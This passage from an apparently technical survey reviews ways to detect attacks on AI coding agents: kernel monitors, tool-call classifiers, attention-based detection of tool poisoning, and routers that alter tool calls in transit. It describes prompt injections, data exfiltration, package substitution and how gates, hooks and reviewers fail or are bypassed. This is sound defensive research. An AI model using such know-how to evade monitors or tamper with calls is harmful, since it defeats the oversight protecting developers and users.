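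On this evidence, traffic analysis helps eavesdroppers more than defenders. An eavesdropper can benefit from recognising a few relevant conversations even after missing most of them, while a defender has to catch most attacks without many false alarms. Defenders also usually have better evidence than traffic patterns, because the company owns the machines. They can more realistically use traffic analysis to identify which agents and models are on a network, including unapproved ones. Padding traffic to protect users from eavesdroppers will make this harder too.

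### Recording activity in the operating system kernel

To start another program, open a file or connect to a server, a program must make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, a monitor can record these calls with eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the kernel after an automatic safety check.

These records lack the reason for an action. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built a monitor that tries to connect each action to the model response that caused it. It works in five steps:

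1. It attaches probes to the encryption library that the agent program uses, and copies prompts before encryption and responses after decryption.
2. It records new processes, opened files and network connections in the kernel.
3. It builds a family tree of processes and discards events from programs that the agent did not start, directly or indirectly.
4. It links the remaining events to a response if they follow within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if a file name, address or command in the response reappears in a system call.
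5. It gives the combined record to a second language model, which judges whether the actions fit the agent's task.

If a response contains the command `npm install lodash` and the agent program starts a shell with the same command a fraction of a second later, the process tree, the timing and the text all link the shell to the response. This approach needs no company gateway or root certificate, although the monitor still handles private conversations in plain text. Like a hook in the agent program, it captures only the response that the router delivered, so it would not reveal that a package had been substituted before delivery.

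Zheng and colleagues tested detection on one prompt injection, in which a web page caused a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. The monitor reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model classified the actions as inconsistent with the task. This shows that the method can work, but one case is not enough to estimate recall or the false alarm rate.

Timing and process ancestry fail to link an action to the model interaction that caused it when the action happens later or in an unrelated process. If an agent writes a script and the system's scheduler runs it an hour later, the scheduler is the parent of the new process and the time window has passed. To handle such cases, *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels each model interaction. When a labelled process writes a file, the file receives the label, and any process that later opens the file inherits it. The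 monitor traced a delayed action of this kind back to the original request. It also traced a command in one session to an instruction that an agent had written into a file in an earlier session.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method but leaves out the conversation. Its monitor marks processes and files that an agent has influenced, so an investigator can trace that influence without reading any prompts. The investigator has to look elsewhere for the reason for an action.

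| Monitor | What it adds to the kernel records | Slowdown in tests | Evidence of detection or tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight (Zheng and colleagues) | Text of prompts and responses, linked by timing and content | 0.4–4.9% | One prompt injection |
| AgentLoupe (Bao and colleagues) | Text, plus labels that persist on files and connections | 4.5–8.0% | Two staged attacks |
| Agent-Warden (Cui and colleagues) | Persistent marks on processes and files, without text | 0.2–3.5% | One staged chain of events |

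The slowdowns come from different machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the three systems. However, Bao and colleagues ran AgentSight on their own machine, where it slowed the same three tasks by 1.7% to 4.5%. All these slowdowns look tolerable for a coding agent, which spends much of its time waiting for the model.

The accuracy of the links is a bigger uncertainty. If a marked process writes to a file that many programs read, the mark can spread until it covers much of the machine. Agent-Warden's design allows some of this spread, since it marks a parent process whenever a marked child ends. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt and keeping a reference to the old one. But Bao and colleagues acknowledge they have not measured how often their labels create false links or miss real ones.

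A kernel monitor also covers only its own machine and depends on that machine's kernel remaining trustworthy. *Detecting Shadow AI* states that the endpoint monitoring it studied does not cover agents that run entirely in the cloud or agents inside virtual machines.

### A database read followed by an upload

An invented example shows what a defender gains by combining network and host records. A developer asks a coding agent to summarise last week's sales. A malicious package in the project makes the agent's script copy the whole customer database to a cloud storage account. The machine's backup program uploads files to the same storage service every hour. The host monitor records when a program opens a connection, but not how much data the program sends.

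| Evidence | What the record shows | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | At 09:14:09 the machine starts sending 12 MB to the storage service | Whether this is the usual backup |
| Host alone | At 09:14:03 a script started by the agent program opens the customer database; at 09:14:09 it connects to an address owned by a large cloud company | Which service it used, and whether it sent the database or a short status message |
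| Both joined | The script that opened the database sent 12 MB to the storage service six seconds later | Whether the 12 MB came from the database, whose account received it, and whether the developer wanted the upload |

The operator joins the records by matching the machine's address, the time and the port number, which distinguishes one connection from another on the same machine. If a gateway changes the port number on the way out, the operator also needs the gateway's records.

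The joined record rules out the backup program and justifies an investigation. The text of the request would strengthen the case, because a sales summary doesn't require an upload. But if the developer had asked the agent to share a customer export with a supplier through the same service, the joined record could be identical for an honest upload and a theft. To tell them apart, the operator would have to find out who owned the storage account, which neither monitor recorded.

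### How well host evidence detects attacks

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the value of combining evidence across a much larger set of 4,047 recorded agent sessions. They compared system calls with application evidence, meaning the prompt, the tool descriptions and the agent's transcript. The attacks included altered versions of 31 real MCP servers, poisoned files and web pages, and harmful requests from users. Each session ran in its own container, an isolated environment on the machine, and the researchers recorded system calls with an older tracing tool instead of eBPF.

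Researchers tested ten detectors, from decision-tree methods to language models. When they withheld one family of attacks from training and tested on it, XGBoost, a decision-tree method, had an AUROC of 0.750 with system calls alone and 0.850 with both kinds of evidence. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best result for seven of the ten detectors, but the highest score, 0.922, came from a small language model trained on system calls alone.

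The average AUROC of the ten detectors shows where each kind of evidence was useful. These figures come from an easier test, in which the detectors were trained on every type of attack.

| Type of attack | Application evidence | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool copies credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Retrieved text misleads the agent | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| An attacker manipulates the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

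The copied credentials never appeared in the agent's transcript, but the file operations appeared in the kernel record. Misleading text, by contrast, changed what the agent wrote without causing unusual system calls.

Falco, a widely used open-source monitor, performed close to chance with its default rules, with an AUROC of about 0.57. Those rules suit servers with fairly stable routines, but an agent may start shells and read many files during ordinary work.

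The researchers' definition of an attack probably made detection easier. They counted a session as malicious only if the recorded evidence showed the attack taking effect, so the scores apply only to attacks that left a trace. When they also counted sessions in which poisoned material was present but had no recorded effect, including those in which the agent never used it, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.18. An operator might reasonably not want an alarm for every such session, but would want to know about a poisoned tool before it did any damage.

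A detector may also need retraining when the agent program changes. King and colleagues applied their trained detectors to 592 sessions from a different agent program and model. XGBoost still scored 0.842, but another detector, TabPFN, fell to 0.662. TabPFN had relied on the number of temporary files. Claude Code creates these files in every session, but the other program often created none.

The containers also made detection easier, because every recorded event belonged to a known session. On a developer's laptop, an agent shares the machine with an editor, a browser and a backup program, so a detector must first work out which events belong to the agent. King and colleagues left that problem to future work, along with linking events to individual tool calls.

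## Experiments on detecting attacks in tool-call records

Each entry in a record of tool calls contains a tool's name, its arguments and its response. Every entry is something the agent did, so a detector that uses the record does not have the host monitor's problem of working out which events on a machine belong to an agent. Zavrak's study, published in May 2026, tested how well a detector can recognise attacked sessions from this record alone, and how much of a good score can come from the design of the test.

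### How a session becomes a graph

Zavrak's detector represents each session as a graph, with tool calls as points joined by links. Some links join consecutive calls. Others join an earlier call to a later one when text from the start of the earlier call's response reappears in the later call's arguments. If an agent reads a customer file and then emails the file's first line to someone, both kinds of link connect the two calls.

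Zavrak compared two descriptions of each call. The metadata description consists of the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments, here a number from 0 to 9,999. Identical arguments always have the same hash, but similar arguments usually have unrelated hashes, so the hash doesn't indicate what the arguments mean. The content description consists of two embeddings, one for the arguments and one for the response. An embedding is a list of numbers that a sentence encoder, a small language model, produces from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

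A graph neural network then scores the session in three steps:

1. It updates the numbers for each call using those of the calls linked to it, and repeats this once.
2. It takes the average and the maximum of each number over all calls, which gives a description of fixed length for the whole session.
3. A classifier turns that description into a score for how likely the session is to contain an attack.

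### Test data and results

The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It contains 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In an attacked session, the attacker changes a tool's arguments, its response or, in about 82% of cases, both. Zavrak used 70% of the tasks for training, 10% to decide when to stop training and 20% for testing, so every test session came from a task not used in training. The published scores are averages over three such runs.

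ATBench, the other dataset, has 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions with 2,084 different tools. Its attacks include prompt injections, malicious tools and jailbreaks, which are requests written to make a model break its rules. Half of its sessions have at most two or three calls. The sessions do not share a set of tasks, so Zavrak divided them at random, keeping the proportion of attacked sessions the same in each part.

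| Model | Features | AUROC on RAS-Eval | AUROC on ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network (GraphSAGE) | Metadata | 0.640 | Not reported |
| Graph network (GraphSAGE) | Content | 0.917 | 0.762 |
| Neural network without links | Content | 0.896 | Not reported |
| Logistic regression | Content | 0.917 | 0.743 |
| Random forest | Content | 0.974 | 0.784 |
| XGBoost | Content | 0.975 | 0.758 |

Adding the text greatly improved the same graph model's score, although the metadata score of 0.640 is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.106 over the three runs. Zavrak's tables are also inconsistent about which model produced that score. One lists it under GraphSAGE and another under GAT, a different graph network. GAT scored 0.891 with content features, so text has a clear advantage whichever model produced the 0.640.

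The links between calls mattered much less. Random forest and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, did not use the links and still beat every graph network on RAS-Eval. Zavrak concluded that most of the useful information was in the embeddings. Tree ensembles are also simpler for an operator to train and run, but the monitor needs the full text of the calls.

On RAS-Eval, XGBoost caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of harmless ones. On ATBench, random forest caught 61.3% and wrongly flagged 21.1%. Zavrak attributes the drop to shorter sessions and subtler attacks. XGBoost scored 0.986 on a third test, which combined the two datasets with 832 harmless sessions from another source. Because that source contributed no attacks, a model could raise its score by learning to recognise sessions from it.

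Training also requires labelled examples of attacks. In a separate five-way test, GAT's AUROC on RAS-Eval fell from 0.944 to 0.800 when it had only a tenth of the labels. Training the network on harmless sessions first did not help, and with a tenth of the labels it lowered the score further, to 0.686.

### Which alterations the detector missed

For one of the three runs, Zavrak broke down GraphSAGE's recall by type of attack.

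| What the attacker changed | Attacked sessions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and responses | 527 | 0.869 |
| Responses only | 77 | 0.818 |
| Arguments only | 57 | 0.368 |

Of these attacks, changing only the arguments most resembles a malicious router replacing the package name in an install command. The model caught about 21 of 57 such sessions (37%). The 95% interval would be about 26% to 50% if the sessions were independent, but sessions from the same task probably are not, so the true interval is probably wider. Zavrak's explanation for the misses is that replacing a single value, such as a file path, changes the embedding so little that the result can fall within normal variation.

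Recall was about 82% across all 661 attacked sessions, but that figure hides this weakness because four-fifths of the attacks changed both arguments and responses. If the three types of attack had been equally common, recall would have been about 69%.

### How random splits inflated the scores

Zavrak also tested GAT on RAS-Eval with sessions split at random rather than by task. AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 with metadata and from 0.891 to 0.992 with content.

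RAS-Eval has an average of about 47 attacked and 8 harmless sessions per task, so a random split puts sessions from almost every task in both the training and the test data. Sessions from the same task tend to use the same tools, often with the same arguments. A model can memorise which combinations of tools and arguments came from attacked sessions and recognise them in the test data. The hash helps with this because repeated arguments always produce the same number, but it is of little use for a new task, where the arguments are different.

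A company's agents will keep receiving new tasks, so the lower scores are a better guide to performance in practice. Someone who saw only the results from the random split might conclude that metadata is enough and that they don't need to store any text.

Even with tasks kept apart, a detector might learn the writing style of one model, glm-4-flash, and use it as a sign of attack, because that model produced all the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval, while the harmless ones came from eight language models. Zavrak tried to identify glm-4-flash from the metadata of harmless sessions and failed, with an AUROC of 0.41. That test did not cover style in the text, and there were too few harmless glm-4-flash sessions for a fair comparison within that model.

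Zavrak acknowledges that attacks on agents in real use may differ from those in research benchmarks. The detector classifies a session only after it has ended, so it suits audits and investigations but not blocking attacks in progress.

### New tools and new data

In an October 2026 paper, Abbasi and colleagues cite Zavrak's finding about random splits and ask what else a standard test might miss. They also examine how the rarity of attacks affects alarms. They tested simple detectors of their own, a reconstruction of one published design and a released monitor. They did not rerun Zavrak's detector, and none of the eleven evaluations they found in searches up to September 2026 was an independent repeat of it.

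One of their tests used tools that were missing from the training data. When fewer than about half of the test calls used familiar tools, the ranking of the detectors reversed. This happened because a detector that represents every unfamiliar tool by a single "unknown" input is never trained on that input, so its response is arbitrary. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely removed the reversal. Zavrak's split separated the training and test tasks, but some test tools also appeared in training, so it cannot show how the detector would respond when a company connects a new MCP server.

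Detectors failed more seriously when tested on a different benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic sessions, and tested them on recorded agent runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, which is about chance. One of these detectors scored 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo, probably because it had learned features of the benchmark, such as fixed phrases in its attacks. Zavrak trained and tested detectors on each dataset separately or on a mixture, so that study did not measure how a detector trained on RAS-Eval performs on ATBench.

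AlignmentCheck, the released monitor, did better, though it was not trained on either benchmark. It prompts a language model with the user's request and the agent's actions so far to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. With an open model, its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930. Giving a monitor the user's request may therefore help it work with new data, though one benchmark is limited evidence. Abbasi and colleagues also note that a single model produced 81% of the compromised AgentDojo sessions. AlignmentCheck's built-in decision rule was still too sensitive for rare attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacked, only 9.6% of its alarms would be correct.

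Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Reading the model's attention

A tool-call record shows what an agent did but usually gives little evidence of why. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the model's internal attention weights to find the reason for a call. These weights determine how strongly a language model draws on each earlier piece of text when it writes a word. Its detector uses them to identify tool poisoning that leads an agent to misuse a different tool.

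After the model writes a tool call, MindGuard divides the text that the model received into parts, such as the user's request and the description of each tool. It filters out words that attract attention regardless of meaning, then adds up the squared attention weights from the call to each part. For every tool that the model did not call, it computes a ratio:

influence of the uncalled tool ÷ (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool)

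MindGuard raises an alarm if any ratio exceeds a threshold. Suppose a user asks an agent to create a directory, but a poisoned tool description makes the agent read a private key instead. If the poisoned description has an influence of 0.6, the request 0.3 and the file-reading tool 0.2, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.2. At a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard would flag the call and identify the poisoned tool as the source. The numbers in this example are invented.

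The calculation takes less than a second and finishes before the call runs, so the agent program can still block the call. But only someone with access to the model's internals can perform the calculation, such as a model provider or an organisation that runs an open model itself. A company that reaches a closed model through a router cannot examine the model's attention weights.

Wang and colleagues tested seven configurations of five open models. They report an average precision (a summary of precision across all levels of recall) of 94% to 99% when the harmless calls came from sessions without any poisoned tool. When a poisoned description was present but had not affected the harmless calls, average precision ranged from 81.6% to 98.1%.

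The choice of threshold matters a great deal. These are the results for Qwen3-8b, one of the smaller models, without its reasoning mode.

| Threshold | Recall | False positives, poisoned description present | False positives, no poisoned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The recall figures come from only 68 successful attacks. The zero in the last column comes from 479 calls, so by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%.

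Behaviour monitors might detect tool poisoning from the call it causes, which still appears in the record. A monitor that has the user's request, such as AlignmentCheck, might notice that creating a directory does not require a private key. Wang and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in arguing that behaviour monitors are fundamentally ineffective against tool poisoning because the poisoned tool never has to run. MindGuard has the advantage that it can also identify the tool description responsible for the call.

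Its scope is narrow, however. The test excluded calls to the poisoned tool itself, on the assumption that ordinary permission controls would catch them. Attention weights also describe the call as the model wrote it, so they can't show whether a router later changes a package name. Wang and colleagues argue informally that an attacker would struggle to avoid detection, but they don't prove it.

### Learning an agent's normal routine

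A gateway can log the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls without access to the model. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns an agent's usual procedure from such logs. One of the test agents, which directs patients to hospital departments, looks up a patient's symptoms, analyses them and then calls the tools of the departments it recommends.

TraceAegis uses past sessions to determine which tools normally come before others and divides each session into short sequences, such as symptom lookup, analysis and referral to orthopaedics. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurs, for example that knee or arm pain precedes an orthopaedic referral. TraceAegis flags a new session if it contains an unfamiliar sequence or if a familiar one occurs under the wrong conditions, such as when the agent refers a patient with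 foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests, using five language models. Recall ranged from 93% to 97% for the clinic agent and from 71% to 93% for the purchasing agent. Zavrak gives TraceAegis an F1 score above 0.94, but in the original results, three of the ten combinations of model and agent exceeded that score.

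The results tables do not give false-positive rates, but the published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with about 300 abnormal and 300 harmless sessions per agent. On that assumption, the false-positive rate ranged from 1% to 36%. When Liu and colleagues simply asked GPT-OSS-120B to judge the clinic agent's sessions, it caught 233 of 300 abnormal ones and raised 6 false alarms. As part of TraceAegis, the same model caught 291 but also raised 23 false alarms.

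The team also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's production system for finding software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 deliberately altered sequences, including some in which the agent wrote its report before finishing the checks. The paper gives no false-positive rate for this exercise, so the result shows only that the method can find planted anomalies in a real workflow.

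All three systems follow fairly fixed procedures, which suits anomaly detection. For a coding agent, TraceAegis would either need a very large history of normal work or flag many legitimate sessions.

### Detectors that read OpenTelemetry traces

Companies that already collect OpenTelemetry data might prefer to use it to detect attacks instead of adding another monitor. An OpenTelemetry trace records one request as a series of timed steps, including calls to models, tools and other agents.

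Del Rosario (2025), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to classify such traces. The training used 80,851 examples, 35,026 of them synthetic traces, followed by 141 targeted examples. The final model correctly answered 74% of the questions in a multiple-choice security test, up from 43% for the original model.

The model performed much worse on actual traces. It classified 9 of 15 attacks as malicious, a recall of 60%. It also classified 10 of 15 harmless traces as malicious, which gives the 66.7% false-positive rate that Zavrak cites. It labelled the other 11 traces "suspicious", so it recognised none of the harmless traces as harmless. One false alarm was for an agent that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report.

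With 15 harmless traces, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 42% to 85%. Even the lower end would be far too high for routine use. Del Rosario blames the false positives on the training data, an estimated 90% of which focused on attacks, and found that rewording the instructions did not solve the problem. The result is evidence against this model and training set, but it doesn't settle whether OpenTelemetry traces contain enough information to detect attacks. Zavrak's comparison table incorrectly lists the detector as XGBoost or random forest.

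In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used XGBoost to detect malfunctions in traces from a stock-market assistant, such as an agent choosing the wrong tool or getting stuck in a loop. The detector reached 98% accuracy and 97.0% recall, and the published figures imply one false alarm in 271 normal traces, but none of the data contained attacks.

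The labels also made the task easier. Pathak and colleagues counted a trace as abnormal if any agent or tool ran more than once. They also gave XGBoost the total number of steps and the number of distinct steps, which together reveal many repetitions. They split the data randomly, and the paper doesn't mention keeping traces from the same user prompt together, though up to nine traces came from one prompt. The split may have inflated the score, as Zavrak's did.

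### Checking a call before it runs

Most of these detectors examine a finished session. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, March 2026) describes a firewall that checks each call before the agent program runs it. AEGIS is unrelated to TraceAegis. The firewall extracts all the text from the call's arguments, including nested structures, and compares it with 22 fixed patterns for known attacks, such as database commands hidden in ordinary input. It then applies the operator's rules. It can allow a call, block it or hold it for up to five minutes while a person decides.

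AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that Yuan and colleagues had compiled from known techniques. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries containing the word "OR", which also appears in a common form of attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds.

If the 48 attacks had been a random sample, the 3/n rule would still allow a miss rate of up to about 6%. But they were a chosen set of known attacks, so that limit does not apply to new ones. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns may miss unfamiliar variants. A substituted package name would probably also get past the firewall, which protects only calls that go through the software it is connected to.

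### Comparing the detectors

The table gives results at one decision threshold for each detector, except that the TraceAegis row covers all five models and both agents.

| Detector | Access needed | When it decides | Test data | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (Zavrak) | Full text of tool calls | After the session | RAS-Eval, new tasks | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Random forest (Zavrak) | Full text of tool calls | After the session | ATBench | 61.3% | 21.1% |
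| MindGuard (Wang and colleagues) | Attention weights and the text given to the model | Before the call runs | Qwen3-8b: 68 poisoned calls, 744 harmless calls with a poisoned description present | 91.2% | 0.9% |
| TraceAegis (Liu and colleagues) | Gateway logs and a history of normal sessions | After the session | Two simulated office routines | 71–97% | 1–36% (calculated) |
| Language model (Del Rosario) | OpenTelemetry traces | After the session | 15 attacks, 15 harmless traces | 60% | 66.7% |
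| XGBoost (Pathak and colleagues) | OpenTelemetry traces | After the session | Malfunctions of a stock-market assistant | 97.0% | 0.4% (calculated) |
| AEGIS (Yuan and colleagues) | Tool names and arguments | Before the call runs | 48 known attacks, 500 harmless calls | 100% | 1.2% |

The recall figures are not comparable across these detectors because each was tested on different attacks. AEGIS's 100% was measured on known patterns, while XGBoost's 92.7% on RAS-Eval was measured on altered arguments and responses that may contain no recognisable attack string. The figure from Pathak and colleagues does not measure attack detection.

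False-positive rates for single calls and whole sessions are not comparable. MindGuard and AEGIS judge individual calls, while XGBoost judges whole sessions on RAS-Eval. If AEGIS wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls and its errors were independent, about 11% of harmless ten-call sessions would contain at least one false alarm. That would be more than the 7.1% of harmless sessions that XGBoost flagged, although the two sets of harmless activity also differ.

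Another problem is that average precision depends on the share of attacks in the test. On MindGuard's harder test, a detector that scored calls at random would get about 8% with Qwen3-8b but about 77% with Phi-4, because attacks succeeded against Phi-4 much more often. MindGuard's 96.8% for Phi-4 is therefore a smaller improvement over chance than its 93.4% for Qwen3-8b.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable when the data and split stay the same. Two examples are the advantage of text over metadata on RAS-Eval and the extra detections and false alarms from adding TraceAegis to GPT-OSS-120B.

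## Experiments on tool calls altered between model and agent

Zavrak's detector did worst on sessions where the attacker had changed only a call's arguments, which is what a tampering router does. In 2026 three research teams built such routers in the laboratory and measured whether agent programs accept the altered calls and whether developer-side defences catch them.

### Why encryption does not protect the call

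A router ends the developer's encrypted connection and opens another to the provider, so it can change a tool call without breaking encryption. The certificate check succeeds because the developer has entered the router's address in the agent program's settings. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an intruder on the network, who would have to forge a certificate or break the encryption to get the same text. Stricter certificate checks don't help, because they only confirm the router's identity.

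Most agent software allows this arrangement. Luo and colleagues looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial router. Of the 25 that were interactive agents or chat programs, 23 let users supply their own key or a custom address.

A hypothetical example shows why the altered call looks normal. A user asks an agent to book a meeting room, and the booking tool's schema requires a room name, a start time and a duration in minutes.

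| Field | Schema requires | As the model wrote it | As the router delivered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A listed tool | `book_room` | `book_room` |
| Room | Text | Birch | Cedar |
| Start | Time | 14:00 | 14:00 |
| Minutes | Whole number | 30 | 30 |

Both versions satisfy the schema, and the agent program would execute either. A monitor that compared the user's request with the call could notice the change if the user had asked for Birch by name, but if the user had asked for any free room, nothing in the conversation would contradict Cedar.

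### What four agent programs accepted

For the laboratory tests in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (April 2026), Liu and colleagues built a router that altered tool calls. They connected it to the agent programs OpenClaw, OpenCode, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and sent 1,000 requests through each program for every type of attack. None of the four programs checked that the response was intact. Plainly altered commands arrived in a valid format every time, and install commands with a substituted package name did so 99.6% of the time.

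These percentages measure how often altered calls were delivered to the agent. Liu and colleagues did not count how often those calls ran, and a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped them. The missing check matters more than the exact rates, and developers could not add it by improving the agent program alone, because providers do not sign their responses.

### A policy gate, a screen and a log

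Liu and colleagues then tested three defences that a developer can use without the provider's help. Scripts generated both the harmless and the altered test calls, so the results describe synthetic samples, not changes made by real routers.

The policy gate blocks any shell command that downloads from a domain not on an approved list or installs a package not on a second approved list. In the test, it blocked all 500 plainly altered commands and all 500 install commands with substituted packages. It also blocked 1.0% of 1,000 harmless commands, all of them downloads from mirror sites missing from the domain list.

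The perfect score overstates the gate's effectiveness, because the samples used domains or packages that its rules forbid. The false-positive rate is more informative, although it depends on how complete the lists are. False positives are easy to correct, since the gate stops blocking a mirror site once the operator adds it to the list. When Liu and colleagues tested the gate against attackers who knew its rules, it failed on every sample. They consider it the strongest control that developers can deploy now, but only a coarse filter for obvious cases.

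*NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns an organisation's written policy into rules for tool calls, and a gate that enforces them. With rules from a banking policy, the gate refused all 183 rule-breaking calls that attackers had induced through prompt injection. It let through other injected payments because they complied with the rules.

In Claude Code, a developer could build a policy gate as a hook that runs before each tool call. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* warns that if the hook crashes or times out, it does not block the call, which then runs if the session approves actions automatically. A wrong file path in the settings silently disables the gate. The hook should therefore deny any command it cannot parse, and the developer should confirm that it runs at the first call.

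Anomaly screening scores each call on its features instead of checking it against a list. These features include risky shell patterns and the entropy of the arguments, a measure of how random the text looks.

| Defence | Plain alterations caught | Substituted packages caught | Alterations under set conditions caught | Harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not tested | 1.0% |
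| Screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Screening, stricter threshold | 43.5% | Almost none | Not reported | 1% |

The gate and the screen each flagged about 1% of harmless calls, but the gate caught more than twice as many plain alterations. If 10 in every 100,000 calls were altered, about 1% of the gate's blocks and about 0.4% of the stricter screen's alarms would be correct. Liu and colleagues consider screening useful mainly for deciding which calls a person should review first.

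The third defence is a local log to which the agent program can add entries but not change them. It stores each request and response, the router's address, details of the encrypted connection and a hash of the raw response. After an incident, an investigator can use the log to work out which sessions passed through a suspect router and which keys they exposed, but the log does not prevent attacks. It contains only the response delivered to the agent, so proving that the router changed a call would also require the provider's record. An entry took up about 1.26 KB in the test, but entries that keep the full text of real sessions would be much larger.

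### Replaying a session with one altered call

Whether agent programs go on to execute altered calls was the subject of the July 2026 study by Fu and colleagues. Comparing an attacked session with a normal one is difficult because a model may take a different route each time. Their test system, SIDEL, deals with this by replaying recorded responses:

1. It records an ordinary session in which a coding agent works on a real software issue, and saves every response from the provider.
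2. It restarts the task from the same files and gives the agent the recorded responses.
3. At one randomly chosen turn, it delivers an altered response that contains a malicious tool call.
4. It records whether anything denied the call before execution.

Fu and colleagues wrote 400 malicious calls by hand, split equally among four types: running malicious code, introducing faulty code, leaking private data, and tampering with the project's dependencies or other parts of its supply chain. Of these calls, 277 are shell commands, 74 create files and 49 edit existing files. The researchers used each call once on each of three tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs per setting.

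They also tested alterations at four levels of subtlety. At the simplest level, the router replaces the whole response with the malicious call. At the next, it adds the call to the genuine response. At the two subtlest levels, the surrounding explanation also fits the call.

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the 19,200 altered calls across 16 combinations of program and level. However, all four programs were running in modes that approve every action automatically, so no part of them was meant to refuse calls. This result mainly confirms that these modes contain no hidden safeguard.

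### Permission settings and models

Fu and colleagues tested ten permission settings across the four programs, including planning modes and modes with automated review, and again none blocked any altered calls.

Claude Code's plan mode is meant to be read-only, but it enforces this through an instruction to the model. The instruction has no effect on calls that the router inserts, because they do not come from the model. Another weakness of the automated reviewers was that their requests passed through the same router. A developer who relies on such a reviewer needs to give it a separate connection to its provider.

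The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person answers repeated permission prompts, because they wanted to measure automated behaviour. Their figure of zero therefore doesn't apply to a developer who reads each command before approving it.

Changing the model behind Claude Code did not help either. With automatic approval and the simplest alteration, the block rate was 0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. A safer model can't refuse a call that the router adds after the model has answered. The model receives the call's result on the next turn and might then report a problem, but the block rate counts only denials before execution.

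### What a developer would notice

A developer who checks only whether the agent finished its task would often miss the attack. In the runs by Fu and colleagues, task success fell by 0.91 percentage points with each of the two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with Kimi and Qwen. The average session grew by 0.3 to 2.1 turns. These figures are rough estimates of the effect because the runs covered only three tasks.

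Altered code can also pass its tests and still be insecure. Luo and colleagues altered code edits so that a program would still work but contain a security weakness, then ran the ordinary public tests and a hidden security test. On APPS, a collection of programming exercises, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests had the weakness.

The paper's results on bug fixes for Django, a web framework, are less clear-cut than its summary suggests. The hidden security test failed in 69.0% of altered runs, compared with 10.5% of unaltered ones. But only 51.7% of the altered runs passed the public tests, so as few as 21% could have both passed those tests and contained the weakness.

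The alterations left some traces in timing and token use. In Fu and colleagues' study, an average turn took 2.2 to 2.7 times as long at the two subtlest levels of alteration as at the simplest. The paper gives no times for unaltered sessions alongside these, so it is hard to tell how much they would help a monitor. Luo and colleagues found that 74% of the delay from their alterations fell within the normal variation of honest router traffic. They suggest counting tokens as another check, because the subtler alterations roughly double token use on the affected turn. However, the router reports that count to the client and could misstate it.

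In Luo and colleagues' data, a statistical test of whether a set of responses came from the expected model flagged 54.2% of the runs with subtle alterations, at a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. This result does not fully support their argument that checks after the fact cannot distinguish altered responses from unaltered ones. The test would be useful for auditing a router over many responses, but it comes too late to stop a particular call.

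Human readers might do better than these signals suggest. In one run that Fu and colleagues describe, the agent was fixing a rule in a program that checks database queries when the altered response made it download and run an unrelated script. The script ran without review, but someone reading the commands would have had a fair chance of noticing it. The explanatory text at the subtlest level also wasn't especially convincing. A language model rated how naturally 12 examples of this text continued the session, and their average score was about 54 on a scale from 20 to 100.

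### An allowlist and a separate reviewer

Fu and colleagues tested two added defences with Claude Code. One is an allowlist that checks the domains and package names in a call, much like the policy gate. The other is a second language model that reads a summary of the task, the recent tool calls and the pending call. Its first pass leans strongly towards blocking, and a second pass reconsiders the flagged calls. This time the reviewer connected directly to its provider, so the router could not interfere with it.

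| Defence | Altered calls blocked, simplest level | Altered calls blocked, three subtler levels | Harmless calls as a share of all blocked calls |
|---|---|---|---|
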